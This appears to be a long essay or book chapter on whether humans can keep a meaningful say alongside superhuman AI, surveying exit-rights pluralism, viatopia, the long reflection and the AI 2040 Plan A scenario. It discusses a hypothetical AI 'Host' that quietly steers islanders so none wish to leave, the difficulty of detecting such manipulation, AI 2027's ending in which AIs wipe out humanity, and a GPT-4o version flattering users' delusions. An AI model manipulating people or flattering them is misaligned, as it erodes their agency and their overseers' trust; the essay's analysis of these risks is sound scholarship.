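None of these proposals explains how people as they are now could have a say alongside AI that does every cognitive task better. Tool AI and *Keep the Future Human* would keep that AI from being built, and the treaty in *AI 2040: Plan A* would do so for a time. Advocates of merging accept that far greater minds will exist and try to make sure that some of them are human. The d/acc essays rely on limits in the short run and merging later.

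It may still be reasonable to decline the premise and not build AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Such AI will exist only if companies build it and governments let them. If nobody knew how to shut down a planned reactor, "don't build it" would be a good answer to the question of how to live next to it. People who decline can also change their minds later, whereas a society that has handed over control may not be able to take it back. According to the website for *Keep the Future Human*, going further would remain an option, given strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion, and Aguirre allows that people might one day choose to let machines run the world.

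Some evidence suggests that people would accept a delay more readily than a permanent ban. Nearly every expert interviewed for *AI Pathways* preferred Tool AI, at least in the near term. One reader commented on the Foresight Institute's announcement that only one of 39 people in a survey on the same forum had supported banning agents. A member of the project's team replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution, and might have reacted differently to one "locked in forever". In each of Buterin's nine Twitter polls from 2023, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade for everyone to letting a single group have it first. The polls were small and his followers are hardly typical, but the result was the same whether the group was a company, a government or an international body.

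Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. If he is even partly right, two years without faster chips could matter a great deal, but only if people use that time to work out how to live with the AI that comes afterwards.

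## Many communities with a right to leave

Buterin wants people to use any delay to work out how to live with advanced AI. One proposal would let them reach different answers. People would form communities on whatever terms they liked, and a central authority would do little more than keep the peace and protect exit rights, which are enforceable rights to leave a community for another or to found a new one. A climber who wants a valley without rescue robots and a neighbour who wants to upload her mind could then both get what they want.

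### Nozick's framework

The classic version is in Part III of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Earlier in the book, Nozick argues from individual rights for a night-watchman state that also enforces contracts. In Part III he reaches the same conclusion by what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* calls the utopian route.

Robert Nozick's framework for utopia starts with a thought experiment. You can imagine any world you like and it will exist, with you in it, but everyone else in it has the same power. If you imagine a world where everybody worships you, the worshippers will imagine a better one and leave. Nozick calls a world an "association" if everyone in it is free to leave, and an "east-berlin" if some people are not. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. Thousand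 Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that leaving a world or creating a new one takes no money or effort in this model.

Nozick argues that in a stable world, each person gets roughly what their presence is worth to everyone else, as in a competitive labour market. If someone took more from the others than they gave, the others would move to an otherwise identical world without that person. The others also cannot exploit a useful member, such as a good surgeon, because she could get better terms in another world.

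Nozick lists several ways the real world differs from his model: people can't create worlds, moving is expensive, neighbours get in each other's way, and a community may hide from its members what life is like elsewhere. He still thinks free communities are the best approximation. One reason is that people differ, and he asks whether any single way of life could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Hugh Hefner. Another is that good things conflict, so no society can have them all. Finally, Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes his view that even if one ideal pattern existed, it is "enormously unlikely" that anyone could plan it, so it is better to try many patterns and let people abandon the bad ones. Each community can be as strict or as communist as its members agree to make it.

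Cognitive dominance removes an important part of this argument. The surgeon can bargain with her community only because other communities need surgeons. If AI performs surgery better and more cheaply, her community loses little when she leaves, and another gains little by admitting her. She may still be welcome as a friend or choir singer, but in Nozick's model a person whom nobody needs gets almost nothing. To pass the *livelihood* test, the framework would have to guarantee people some land or income that they keep when they move.

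### Archipelago

Scott Alexander, who now defends handover, filled in many of the practical details in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). In the essay, a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians set up one community, lesbian separatists another, and people who want to lose weight a third, where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge.

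A central government, UniGov, uses an army funded by all the communities to stop invasions and serious pollution. Each community decides how much outside information to let in, so nobody may broadcast films to people who don't want them. Parents who use one island's excellent schools and then move away to avoid its taxes may have to keep paying them. Anyone may live in the capital, so people have somewhere to go if no other community wants them, but Alexander doesn't explain how they would support themselves there.

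UniGov intervenes most over children. If a daughter in the Christian community turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, she can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free flight out. If anyone tries to stop her, UniGov burns the city. Young children may not know they can leave, so UniGov also enforces strict child-rearing laws and makes every child attend a class about the other communities.

Many parents would hate this. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, partly because high school would expose them to a way of life the Amish reject. Nozick wrote that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but that a community might not want them to know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. Alexander sides with the child, probably rightly, because a right to leave is no use to someone who doesn't know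 there is anywhere to go. But UniGov then has to do more than keep the peace, because it has to decide what counts as a fair picture of the world.

Alexander doubts that many people would use a right to leave. Almost nobody moves from the United States to Canada, even though it is next door, rich and mostly English-speaking, and has policies many Americans prefer. Jobs, property, friends and family keep them at home. AI could translate, handle the paperwork and make jobs matter less, but people would still have to leave behind friends and relatives who didn't want to move.

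### Abundance and bargaining

Even a good framework will not last if powerful groups gain by breaking it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could reduce this temptation by making everyone much richer. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) calls the result Paretotopia, after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It would include many compatible policies and ways of life. Billionaires would still be the richest and would build starships, but even the world's poorest people would have orbital spacecraft.

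Suppose two countries each own half of everything, and total resources grow 1,000-fold. If they share equally, each has 1,000 times what it started with. If one seizes 90%, it has 1,800 times. Drexler measures the benefit by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling counts the same. On that scale, the larger share is only about 8.5% better than the equal one. If a failed grab would leave both countries with what they started with, an attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 92%. If total resources grew by only 50%, that threshold would be 41%.

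This is a good reason for China and the United States to share, but it depends on both being able to fight back. Seizing the share of people who can't resist doesn't risk a fight. The argument also depends on extra resources mattering less the more you have, which might not be true of an AI built to expand. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2024 version of the argument on AI Prospects, Drexler admits that people who want power over others remain a problem.

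Communities that share a river or a road also need some way to settle small conflicts. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, suggests giving everyone an AI agent to bargain for them. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining took little time or money, a polluter and a neighbour could make a deal without a regulator. If your child has asthma, your agent asks a high price for diesel trucks to use your street, and a delivery company's agent either pays you and your neighbours or picks another route. The price drops to zero for a woman in labour who needs to reach the hospital.

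Krier also proposes a way to handle people who hold out for absurd sums. If a developer wants to build on a street, each homeowner privately states the least they would accept, and software combines the answers into a single offer. Exaggerating won't raise an owner's payment, but it might prevent the deal. This could greatly reduce UniGov's work, since it would otherwise have to rule on thousands of such disputes.

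But the agents can't decide who starts with which rights. Those rights determine whether the trucking companies pay for polluting or the parents pay for clean air. Krier leaves the choice of rights to existing law and democratic politics. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's website objected that rich people would win because they would have better agents. Krier suggests public vouchers for agents, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours. This comparison understates the problem because, unlike a better phone, a better negotiator can easily leave the other side with a worse deal.

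It also matters who makes the agents. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, hopes they will be "faithful representatives" that keep adjusting to what people want. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of markets with AI agents, predicts that companies will make money from the agents, and says that outcomes depend on whether the agents work within one platform or across several. If your agent works on only one company's platform, you can't leave that company without losing the agent that has learned the most about you.

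### How everyone might get 99%

Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* extends the idea to the whole universe. Nardo distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to parties, from "exotic" ones, such as creating as much happiness as possible anywhere. Mundane values mostly concern Earth and the near future, so having more galaxies does little to satisfy them. Exotic values can be better satisfied with each extra galaxy, even one that nobody can reach for billions of years. People could therefore keep Earth and its surroundings for ordinary life and give the rest to exotic projects. They might agree on this through trade or bargaining, and *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes auctions for space.

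Nardo illustrates the deal by giving the mundane side up to 100 points for nearby resources and up to one point for distant ones, with the reverse for the exotic side. Splitting both kinds of resources equally would give each side 50.5 points. If each side instead takes all of the kind it values more, it gets 100 of a possible 101.

The claim depends on ordinary wants staying limited. If people came to value distant galaxies as much as Earth, the same deal would give them only half of what they wanted. This could happen if they competed for status by owning stars, or told their AIs to make as much money as possible. Nardo gives a 45% chance that the two sides will still want different things when they divide the universe, and only a 30% chance that the division will last. Two further conditions bring the chance of the whole outcome down to about 5%, so Nardo offers it more as a goal than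 as a forecast.

The 99% is also shared among all exotic values, and a reader of *Stratified Utopia* pointed out that groups with rival values would compete for it. If ten groups with incompatible aims divided this distant region equally, each would get about a tenth of what it wanted. Another reader noted that some people's utopias are terrible to other people. One person may want wild nature gone because they think it is full of suffering, while another would hate a world that AI managed completely. Nardo replies that people who worry about suffering on that scale usually care more about distant galaxies than about Earth, but has no good answer for anyone whose exotic values concern Earth itself.

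The "firewalls" that Nardo wants also conflict with the right to leave. They would keep people in the inner regions from learning about the outer ones, since ordinary life might feel trivial beside projects the size of galaxies. Most of these people could move outward after death, if they would agree to it on reflection. But while alive they could not choose to go somewhere they had never heard of, which is what Alexander's compulsory class is meant to prevent.

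### An island that nobody leaves

Imagine an island of 10,000 people run by an AI called the Host, which teaches the children, settles quarrels and chats with everyone each evening. UniGov has an embassy by the harbour that offers free tickets to anywhere, but nobody has asked for one in thirty years.

People may stay on the island because it is a wonderful place to live, or because the Host notices when a young man starts to sound restless and finds him a part in the village play or introduces him to someone he will fall in love with. In either case, the embassy's visitors' book would be empty, and the young man would sincerely say that he was free. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) discusses both AI that steers people's thoughts in ways they experience as voluntary and states that design their members never to want to leave.

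A better test is whether people would leave if they had a good reason to. If the Host began treating one family cruelly and still nobody wanted to go, the right to leave would protect no one. Outsiders would also miss the warning they might have gotten from seeing many people leave.

To find out, UniGov would have to know what the Host says to people and what they would have wanted without it. The evening chats alone add up to 3.65 million a year, and only an AI about as good at persuasion as the Host could reliably tell kindness from manipulation. Or UniGov could pick 200 islanders at random, send them elsewhere for a year and see how many return. If 190 came back, that would be reassuring. If only 60 did, the reason would be unclear, because people make friends wherever they spend a year, and the AI on the next island may be persuasive too. UniGov would also be forcing contented people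 to leave their homes.

Regulating the Host's methods would be more practical, because inspectors would have to examine one AI instead of judging 10,000 minds. UniGov could forbid the Host to alter brains or discourage anyone from leaving, check its training and instructions, and give every islander an adviser from outside. Inspectors would catch crude manipulation this way, but they would probably miss a Host that never mentions leaving and just makes every evening pleasant. It isn't clear that UniGov should forbid this, since a loving grandmother also makes her home pleasant without bringing up leaving.

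The right to leave and the extra rules protect the islanders from being locked in and from the worst tampering, but neither does much for a child whose wishes the Host has shaped since birth. To fix this, an enforcer would have to supervise how every community raises its children, and it would no longer be the thin framework Nozick had in mind.

### Who restrains the enforcer

Nobody can leave UniGov itself, just as a person can leave France but can't easily live outside every state. *Mapping Positive Visions* doubts that this is fatal, and an enforcer with only a few powers gives people fewer reasons to want to leave. But the rules would still be locked in, even if nothing else was. Krier also concedes that no outside court can make a government keep its promises. He hopes that public records will deter governments from cheating, but they can only do so if somebody is still able to punish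 a government that cheats.

The enforcer must also be stronger than any AI it restrains. Suppose 100 equal communities each give it 2% of their resources, so that it has about twice the resources of any one of them. If one community then grows by 10% a year and the rest by 5%, that community overtakes the enforcer in about 16 years. If each community gives 10% instead, this takes about 54 years.

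The other communities could help the enforcer, and together they would stay stronger than the fast grower for much longer. Drexler also argues that defence can be strong enough to keep unequal neighbours safe, in which case a small community wouldn't need to match a large one. Both replies are reasonable, but the first requires the others to act before the fast grower is too strong, and the second requires defensive technology that nobody has built yet.

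A fast-growing community might crowd out the rest without attacking anyone, by buying their land or attracting their children. Advocates of this kind of pluralism can accept some crowding out, because they care more about freedom from domination than about variety. A village isn't wronged if everyone leaves it for a livelier one, but it may be if they leave because they can no longer afford food. One remedy is to give each community land that outsiders can't buy. The Amish number only about 400,000 in North America, but they don't need to keep up with the rest of the economy as long as the law protects their farms. Closing the borders would offer more protection, but Ramsahoye warns that it could trap people in bad communities.

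Status is easier to deal with than one might expect. Nozick suggested elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people would envy each other less if they measured success in different ways. A hundred villages can have a hundred best singers, as long as the singers don't all compare themselves with the best in the world. Nardo adds that people show off with expensive things rather than large ones, so the rich may prefer a house on Earth to a galaxy. Neither point helps with someone who wants to rule the other ninety-nine villages. The enforcer has to stop that person, as governments do now.

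Most of these replies leave humans relying on something much stronger than they are. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued at Duvenaud's July 2025 workshop that we should expect such unequal relationships and try to make them good. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, he says future beings may differ enormously in intelligence and power, and offers parents and children as a model of "healthy asymmetric" relationships. A four-year-old can't leave home or overrule its parents, but usually does well because the parents care about the child. Aiming for good unequal relationships seems more realistic than hoping a right to leave will make humans and superintelligent AI equals.

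The comparison is less reassuring if the stronger party is bad. If parents are cruel, a teacher or a social worker can step in, and they understand the parents well because they are no less capable. Only other AIs could judge the Host in the same way. Children also grow up, whereas under cognitive dominance humans would never catch up. Still, good parents teach their children about the world and help them learn to manage on their own. UniGov could check whether the Host does this too, for example by seeing how well the islanders cope when the Host is switched off for a month.

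## Viatopia and other plans to postpone the choice

Even the founders of UniGov would have to settle some matters at the start, such as who counts as a person, how much land each community gets and what every child must learn. If they got one of these wrong, the mistake would affect every community. Some writers therefore prefer to settle as little as possible until people know more. They leave the final state undescribed and try to work out what a society would need to choose it well.

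### The case against blueprints

Socialists argued about this long before anyone worried about AI. Karl Marx mocked utopians for writing "recipes for the cookshops of the future", as McManus (2026) recalls in *Utopia and the socialist imagination*. Friedrich Engels complained in 1880 that the more detail earlier socialists put into their plans, the further they drifted into fantasy. Both men expected workers to build the new society out of conditions that nobody could foresee. Because of this caution, the Bolsheviks who took power in 1917 could find very little in Marx's extensive writing on capitalism about how to run an economy without it.

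The philosopher Karl Popper had other reasons for distrusting blueprints. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society to a plan, with piecemeal engineering, which changes one institution at a time to remove the worst evils. People learn from a mistake only if they can tell what caused it. When a new unemployment insurance scheme works badly, officials can look for the fault and fix it. But if a government replaces the farms, the courts and the currency in the same year and people go hungry, nobody knows which change to undo. The planners also have a strong reason to silence anyone who complains, because they have staked everything on the plan.

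Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, thought that a perfect society was impossible even in principle, because some good things rule each other out. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, illustrates this with Athens, where citizens participated broadly in politics and had more freedom from interference, and Sparta, which demanded compulsory military service. Both cities had admirable qualities, but no city could have had all of them. A superintelligent planner might overcome part of Popper's objection by predicting what would happen if many institutions changed at once, but it could not overcome Berlin's, because knowing more would not make these qualities compatible.

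### How a few mistakes could lose most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that if we settle for a very good future, it could still fall far short of the best we could achieve. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. But its people might treat digital minds as property. They might stay in one solar system when they could have filled a galaxy with good lives. Or they might misunderstand what makes a life go well and create vast numbers of blissful beings with no friends or knowledge. They might not notice these failures, just as many people in slave-owning societies saw nothing wrong with slavery.

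*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the paper, expresses the idea mathematically, treating the value of a future as the product of many factors. Suppose there are seven independent matters and a society gets each of them 80% right. It would achieve 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the possible value, rather than the 80% it would achieve if the scores were averaged. To achieve half of the possible value, it would have to get every matter about 91% right. A society that got six matters perfectly right and the seventh 10% right would achieve 10%.

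Multiplication is natural when value depends on how many lives there are and how good each one is, so that a tenth as many lives at half the quality gives a twentieth of the value. It is less natural for goods like music and medicine, since dull music does not make a society's medicine any worse. If the values of such goods are added instead, a failure in one loses only the value that good would have contributed.

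The example also assumes that the seven matters are independent. Suppose a society has an 80% chance of answering each of seven questions correctly, and one wrong answer ruins everything. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting all seven right is again 21%. But if the same good or bad judgement decides them all, the chance could be as high as 80%. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes the related point that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them.

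Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future with "21% of the value" of the best one as one that is exactly as good as a gamble with a 21% chance of the best future and a 79% chance of early extinction. Few people would swap a wonderful future for that gamble. The summary acknowledges this and says that its authors' intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years.

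They decide that the intuition is mistaken because the moral theories that support it run into trouble. The most obvious of these theories says that value has a ceiling that a rich civilisation could easily reach. If good and bad things have separate ceilings, then on one natural model, spending one part in 10²² of all resources on bad things loses more than half of the value. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a tiny change in the balance can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one. These are real difficulties, but people can be more confident that the common-sense utopia would be wonderful than that any of these formulas is right, so they can reasonably keep the intuition and keep looking for a better theory.

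### Viatopia

If only a narrow range of futures is near-best, people need to be good at steering towards it. *Viatopia* (January 2026), by William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research nonprofit Forethought, makes this ability the goal. Viatopia is his term for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares us to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but can tell that they should climb to higher ground and look around.

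MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other attitudes. Utopians design an ideal society and head for it. He points out that scores of supposed utopias since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian now, and expects our descendants to find ours abhorrent. Protopians, named after a word from the futurist Kevin Kelly, ignore the big picture and solve the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill puts Popper in this group, and objects that superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and that protopians have no way to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to make the world safer. This is a little unfair to Popper, who did say to tackle the worst evils first. But his method requires people to try a reform, watch the results and correct it. That takes time, and they may not get a second try at building superintelligence.

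MacAskill describes what a viatopia needs by borrowing John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", things like health and freedom of thought that rational people want whatever else they want. For a whole society, the equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, trade, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. A viatopia should also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise public debate so that better arguments win over time. It should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

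He calls the list provisional, and it leaves several of the six tests unresolved. A society can have material abundance even if a few companies own all of it. Anyone who knew how to prevent ruinous competition would already have passed the *stability* test.

MacAskill gives a more exact definition in a note to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* He counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 50% chance of that outcome and a 50% chance of extinction would qualify, while one certain to become the common-sense utopia might not. For people who reject expected-value calculations, he suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, which rules out the society with a 50% chance of extinction.

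Neither definition requires humans to steer, so a society under a benevolent AI ruler could count as a viatopia. But MacAskill lets people judge a future partly by how it came about, so someone could refuse to call a future near-best if it began with a dictator seizing power.

One reader of the newsletter objected to the word "we", arguing that people who can't agree on anything important today won't agree on a direction for civilisation. Charbel Raphael likes the idea of viatopia but also thinks a shared direction is the hard part, because shared values usually come from history rather than design. Raphael offers the UN Charter as a counterexample, since it aligned countries without making them alike.

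### Who does the reflecting

MacAskill and fellow philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed one kind of viatopia, called the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction. Then it would put off irreversible projects, such as settling other star systems, while people worked out what is worth doing. Supporters have suggested that this period could last anything from centuries to millions of years, according to Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*. MacAskill once pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he thought was a tiny delay for a civilisation that might last billions of years.

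In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI do the reflecting, by working out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. A helpful AI gives him box B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to reason like this about everyone's deepest wishes, act where the improved wishes agree, and hold back where they conflict. He meant this as a starting point that could replace itself with something better if that was among people's improved wishes.

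In a long reflection, a Catholic woman who opposes editing the genes of embryos could argue with her opponents for years, and might change her mind or theirs. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI might instead predict that she would come to support gene editing after forty years of reading, and count her as a supporter now.

Her character affects the result in both cases. If she had different values, the AI would make a different prediction. But meaningful agency requires people's choices to change outcomes, and under Yudkowsky's plan she doesn't choose anything. If she protests, the AI can treat the protest as one more opinion that she would give up if she knew more. Yudkowsky considered letting a "last judge" look at the predicted outcome and veto it. That would give a great deal of agency to the judge but none to anyone else.

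The order in which people hear arguments may also affect their conclusions. If so, the woman has several possible improved selves who disagree with one another, and the AI has to pick one. People in a long reflection face the same problem, but they can go back and hear the arguments in another order. The method matters a great deal in both cases, and *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* includes "reflective processes" among the things a society could get disastrously wrong.

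### Choices that cannot wait

Stocker's main objection to the long reflection is that people would have to make many of the big choices before it began. To remove the risk of nuclear war, for example, they might need a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to have either is the sort of question the reflection is meant to answer. MacAskill also hoped that people might enhance their intelligence first so that they would reflect better, but whether humans should redesign themselves is another of those questions. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that for such reasons it may not make sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages.

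AI makes this more pressing. The chip controls that Aguirre and Buterin propose would give great power over everyone's computers to an institution that might be hard to dismantle. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* offers a partial answer by proposing to make new global institutions explicitly temporary and to delay decisions about who owns space.

The UN Charter is a discouraging precedent. Because some members disliked the veto held by the five permanent members of the Security Council, the Charter required the General Assembly to consider, at its tenth annual session, holding a conference to review the whole document. In 1955 the Assembly voted to hold one "at an appropriate time", and seventy-one years later it still hasn't held one. An institution with an expiry date is safer, because its supporters have to win a vote to keep it. But by that date its members may be too powerful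 for anyone to refuse them.

Still, some choices are much easier to reverse than others. Governments could close a joint inspectorate more easily than they could call back colonists who left for another star a century ago. Stocker is right that reaching safety requires some commitments, but people can prefer the ones that leave the most options open.

Groups would also find it hard to keep to the delay. If the first group to settle the galaxy can keep it, each group has a reason to leave early, and a stronger one if it expects others to do the same. Stocker concludes that if everyone knew this, the reflection would have no chance of being completed. That conclusion is too strong, since the same reasoning implies that no arms treaty could last. But treaties work best when inspectors can catch violators before they gain much, and a spacecraft that has already left may be impossible to stop.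 Stocker therefore expects the reflection to need authoritarian institutions.

### World government and the end of the debate

Robin Hanson goes further, arguing that most irreversible change comes from many small, similar choices rather than a few dramatic ones like launching a starship. Nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, for instance, but rebuilding them all now would be enormously expensive. Stopping this kind of change for centuries would require far closer supervision of ordinary life than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would. Hanson thinks such supervision would deserve the name "world government".

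*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of his post, includes a good example. Suppose scientists could stop ageing within a century. A society in long reflection would have to fund research on Alzheimer's disease but forbid anything that extends life beyond 120 until the philosophers had finished deliberating. It is hard to imagine people approaching 120 accepting that ban.

Some people in the discussion defended the long reflection. One pointed out that human societies changed very slowly for most of history, so a static world might suit people better than Hanson thinks. Another suggested forbidding only changes that nobody could ever reverse, and allowing those that are merely very hard to reverse. The reply was that almost any change except extinction could be reversed with enough effort. That seems right, so such a rule would let society drift into a future that nobody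 chose, while a stricter rule would need the government Hanson fears.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that limits on physical progress could weaken the rationality and capacity for moral progress that a long reflection needs. Stocker points out that Aristotle defended slavery while living in a society that depended on it, and that philosophers in a long reflection might defend their own society just as blindly.

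Somebody also has to decide when the reflection ends. Hanson worries that if ending it takes a strong consensus, a small group that has grown used to a static world could keep it going forever. If 51% is enough, a majority could end it while it is ahead and make its values permanent. Choosing a date in advance avoids both problems, but the people choosing it would have to know how long the questions take to answer.

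One reader of MacAskill's essay suggested postponing the choice forever with "viatopia all the way down", a society that always stays open to becoming something better. This would protect each generation's ability to choose, but it needs a permanent rule against permanent rules, which is itself a kind of lock-in. Similarly, Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, so a German majority can't vote to end majority rule. Most people would consider a ban on permanent rules a much smaller loss than a permanent dictatorship, but it is still a loss for anyone who wants something to last, such as people who want to guarantee that nobody ever cuts down a particular forest.

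Stephen Cave, academic director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, tries in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026) to keep the hope in utopian thinking without the overconfidence. The essay appeared in September on the site of the DeepMind Institute, which was started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind but does not speak for Google. Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, describes humanity as facing two incompatible visions, a grand Silicon Valley utopia and an incomprehensible disaster. Cave thinks avoiding disaster is not enough and people must decide which changes they want. Drawing on the turmoil of the twentieth century, he argues for a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope" in which AGI helps to create the conditions for human flourishing.

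Humility is a good answer to Popper, because humble planners will admit mistakes sooner. It is a weaker answer to Stocker and Hanson, because two humble governments can still disagree about when to stop reflecting, and a humble government can lose to a confident one that acts first. A society would need rules for those cases as well as humility.

### What people add if AI reasons better about ethics

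MacAskill now avoids some of these problems by saying that the reflection may not need to last long, because superintelligence would think so much so quickly. Stocker had considered a similar idea. By one estimate, all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10³⁶ mental operations, while a computer the size of a planet could perform a million times as many (10⁴²) every second. It might finish the reflection in days. People would have less time to cheat and would not need to keep the world still for centuries, though they would first have to build the computer safely.

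But people could not take part in a debate that fast. The shorter the long reflection gets, the more it resembles Yudkowsky's plan, in which the AI does the reflecting and people hear the result.

Whether that matters depends partly on what ethics is. If moral truths exist independently of us, as many people think mathematical truths do, human deliberation is a slow check on the AI's answer, useful only if we can spot the errors. If what is good for people depends on what they would endorse after thinking it over, the AI's answer is a forecast of their decision, and even a perfectly accurate forecast doesn't replace the decision. A country would still count the votes even if its exit polls had never been wrong, because voters give a government its authority by choosing it.

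MacAskill expects people to hand more of their decisions to AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that this gives great influence to the few people at AI companies who decide how their models behave. He would like AI to help people reflect on their own values without pressing a particular theory on them, such as Kantianism. He also worries about flattery. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o praised users' obvious delusions as insights, and he thinks milder flattery that reinforces people's political and ethical views could persist. Such flattery could also undermine people's reflection.

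*The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic about human deliberation. It describes people as bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and too badly calibrated to realise it, so more thinking may not be enough even with help from aligned AI. People would first need a long process of correcting their own flaws, and this process might fail. They would also have to judge when they had improved enough, using the judgement they were trying to repair.

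Suppose that after a century of debate, people decide to stay in the solar system and leave the rest of the galaxy empty. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more than a future confined to one solar system. An AI that agreed would think people were giving up almost all the value the future could have. If it overruled them, the debate would have changed nothing. People would have a real say only if the AI let them go ahead with what it considered the worst mistake in history.

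## AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes year by year how the United States and China could enforce a slowdown in AI development. The group released it on 9 July 2026, with supplements on topics including chip inspections, economic growth and the ownership of space. Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, says in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that the aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

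Another author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. When he left in 2024, he was ready to lose shares worth $2 million rather than promise not to criticise the company, according to *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian science site Qubit.

### The two bad endings of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had already forecast how the race to build superhuman AI might go. The forecast has two endings. In the "race" ending, a company presses on despite warning signs, and its AIs eventually wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops in time, builds AIs that its staff can understand, and aligns them. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, but stressed that it was not a recommendation.

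They now sum up the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. In the slowdown ending, a small committee of executives and officials directs the most powerful AIs in the world, and everyone else has to hope that its members are decent. The authors expect the same danger in reality. They argue that even if a company aligned its AIs, a tiny group or a single person would control the only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would present that group with options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. So the slowdown ending solves alignment but fails the *role* test, because almost nobody gets to decide anything.

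### Testing a plan by writing it out

"AI 2040: Plan A" uses scenario scrutiny, which means testing a proposal by writing a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds and seeing where the story stops being plausible. One common proposal is that the most careful company should win the race and then use its lead to slow down. Anyone who writes this as a story has to say how long the lead is and how much of it the company gives up. Kokotajlo once asked about a hundred people both questions, and some 40% of them worked at leading AI companies. Qubit reports that the typical answer was a lead of about three months, of which the company would give up a third. That leaves about one month for making superintelligence safe, and Kokotajlo thinks even three would be far too few.

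The authors suspect that such tests are rare because people who test their own policy may find something wrong with it, and testing a rival's is a lot of work for little gain. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that nobody has publicly worked through any competing plan in nearly as much depth. The plans he links to include Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would like others to write competing scenarios, which would make the plans much easier to compare.

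Stories can mislead too, because each extra detail makes a story less likely but may make it more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though relations could also break off without an invasion.

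*AI 2040: Plan A* presents America's adoption of the plan as a recommendation and only the consequences as a prediction. Its authors also give low odds. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. These figures imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports individual authors' odds of adoption as 3–15%.

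### The deal of 2029

In the scenario, by 2028 reporters and voters keep asking both American presidential candidates what they will do about AI. A series of alarming incidents has convinced the government that it is losing control, but officials fear that if America slows down alone, China will overtake it. In 2029 the president proposes a joint system of regulation. China accepts because its leaders have similar fears about AI and, since they are losing the race, an enforced tie suits them, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander wrote some passages of the scenario but is not one of its listed authors.

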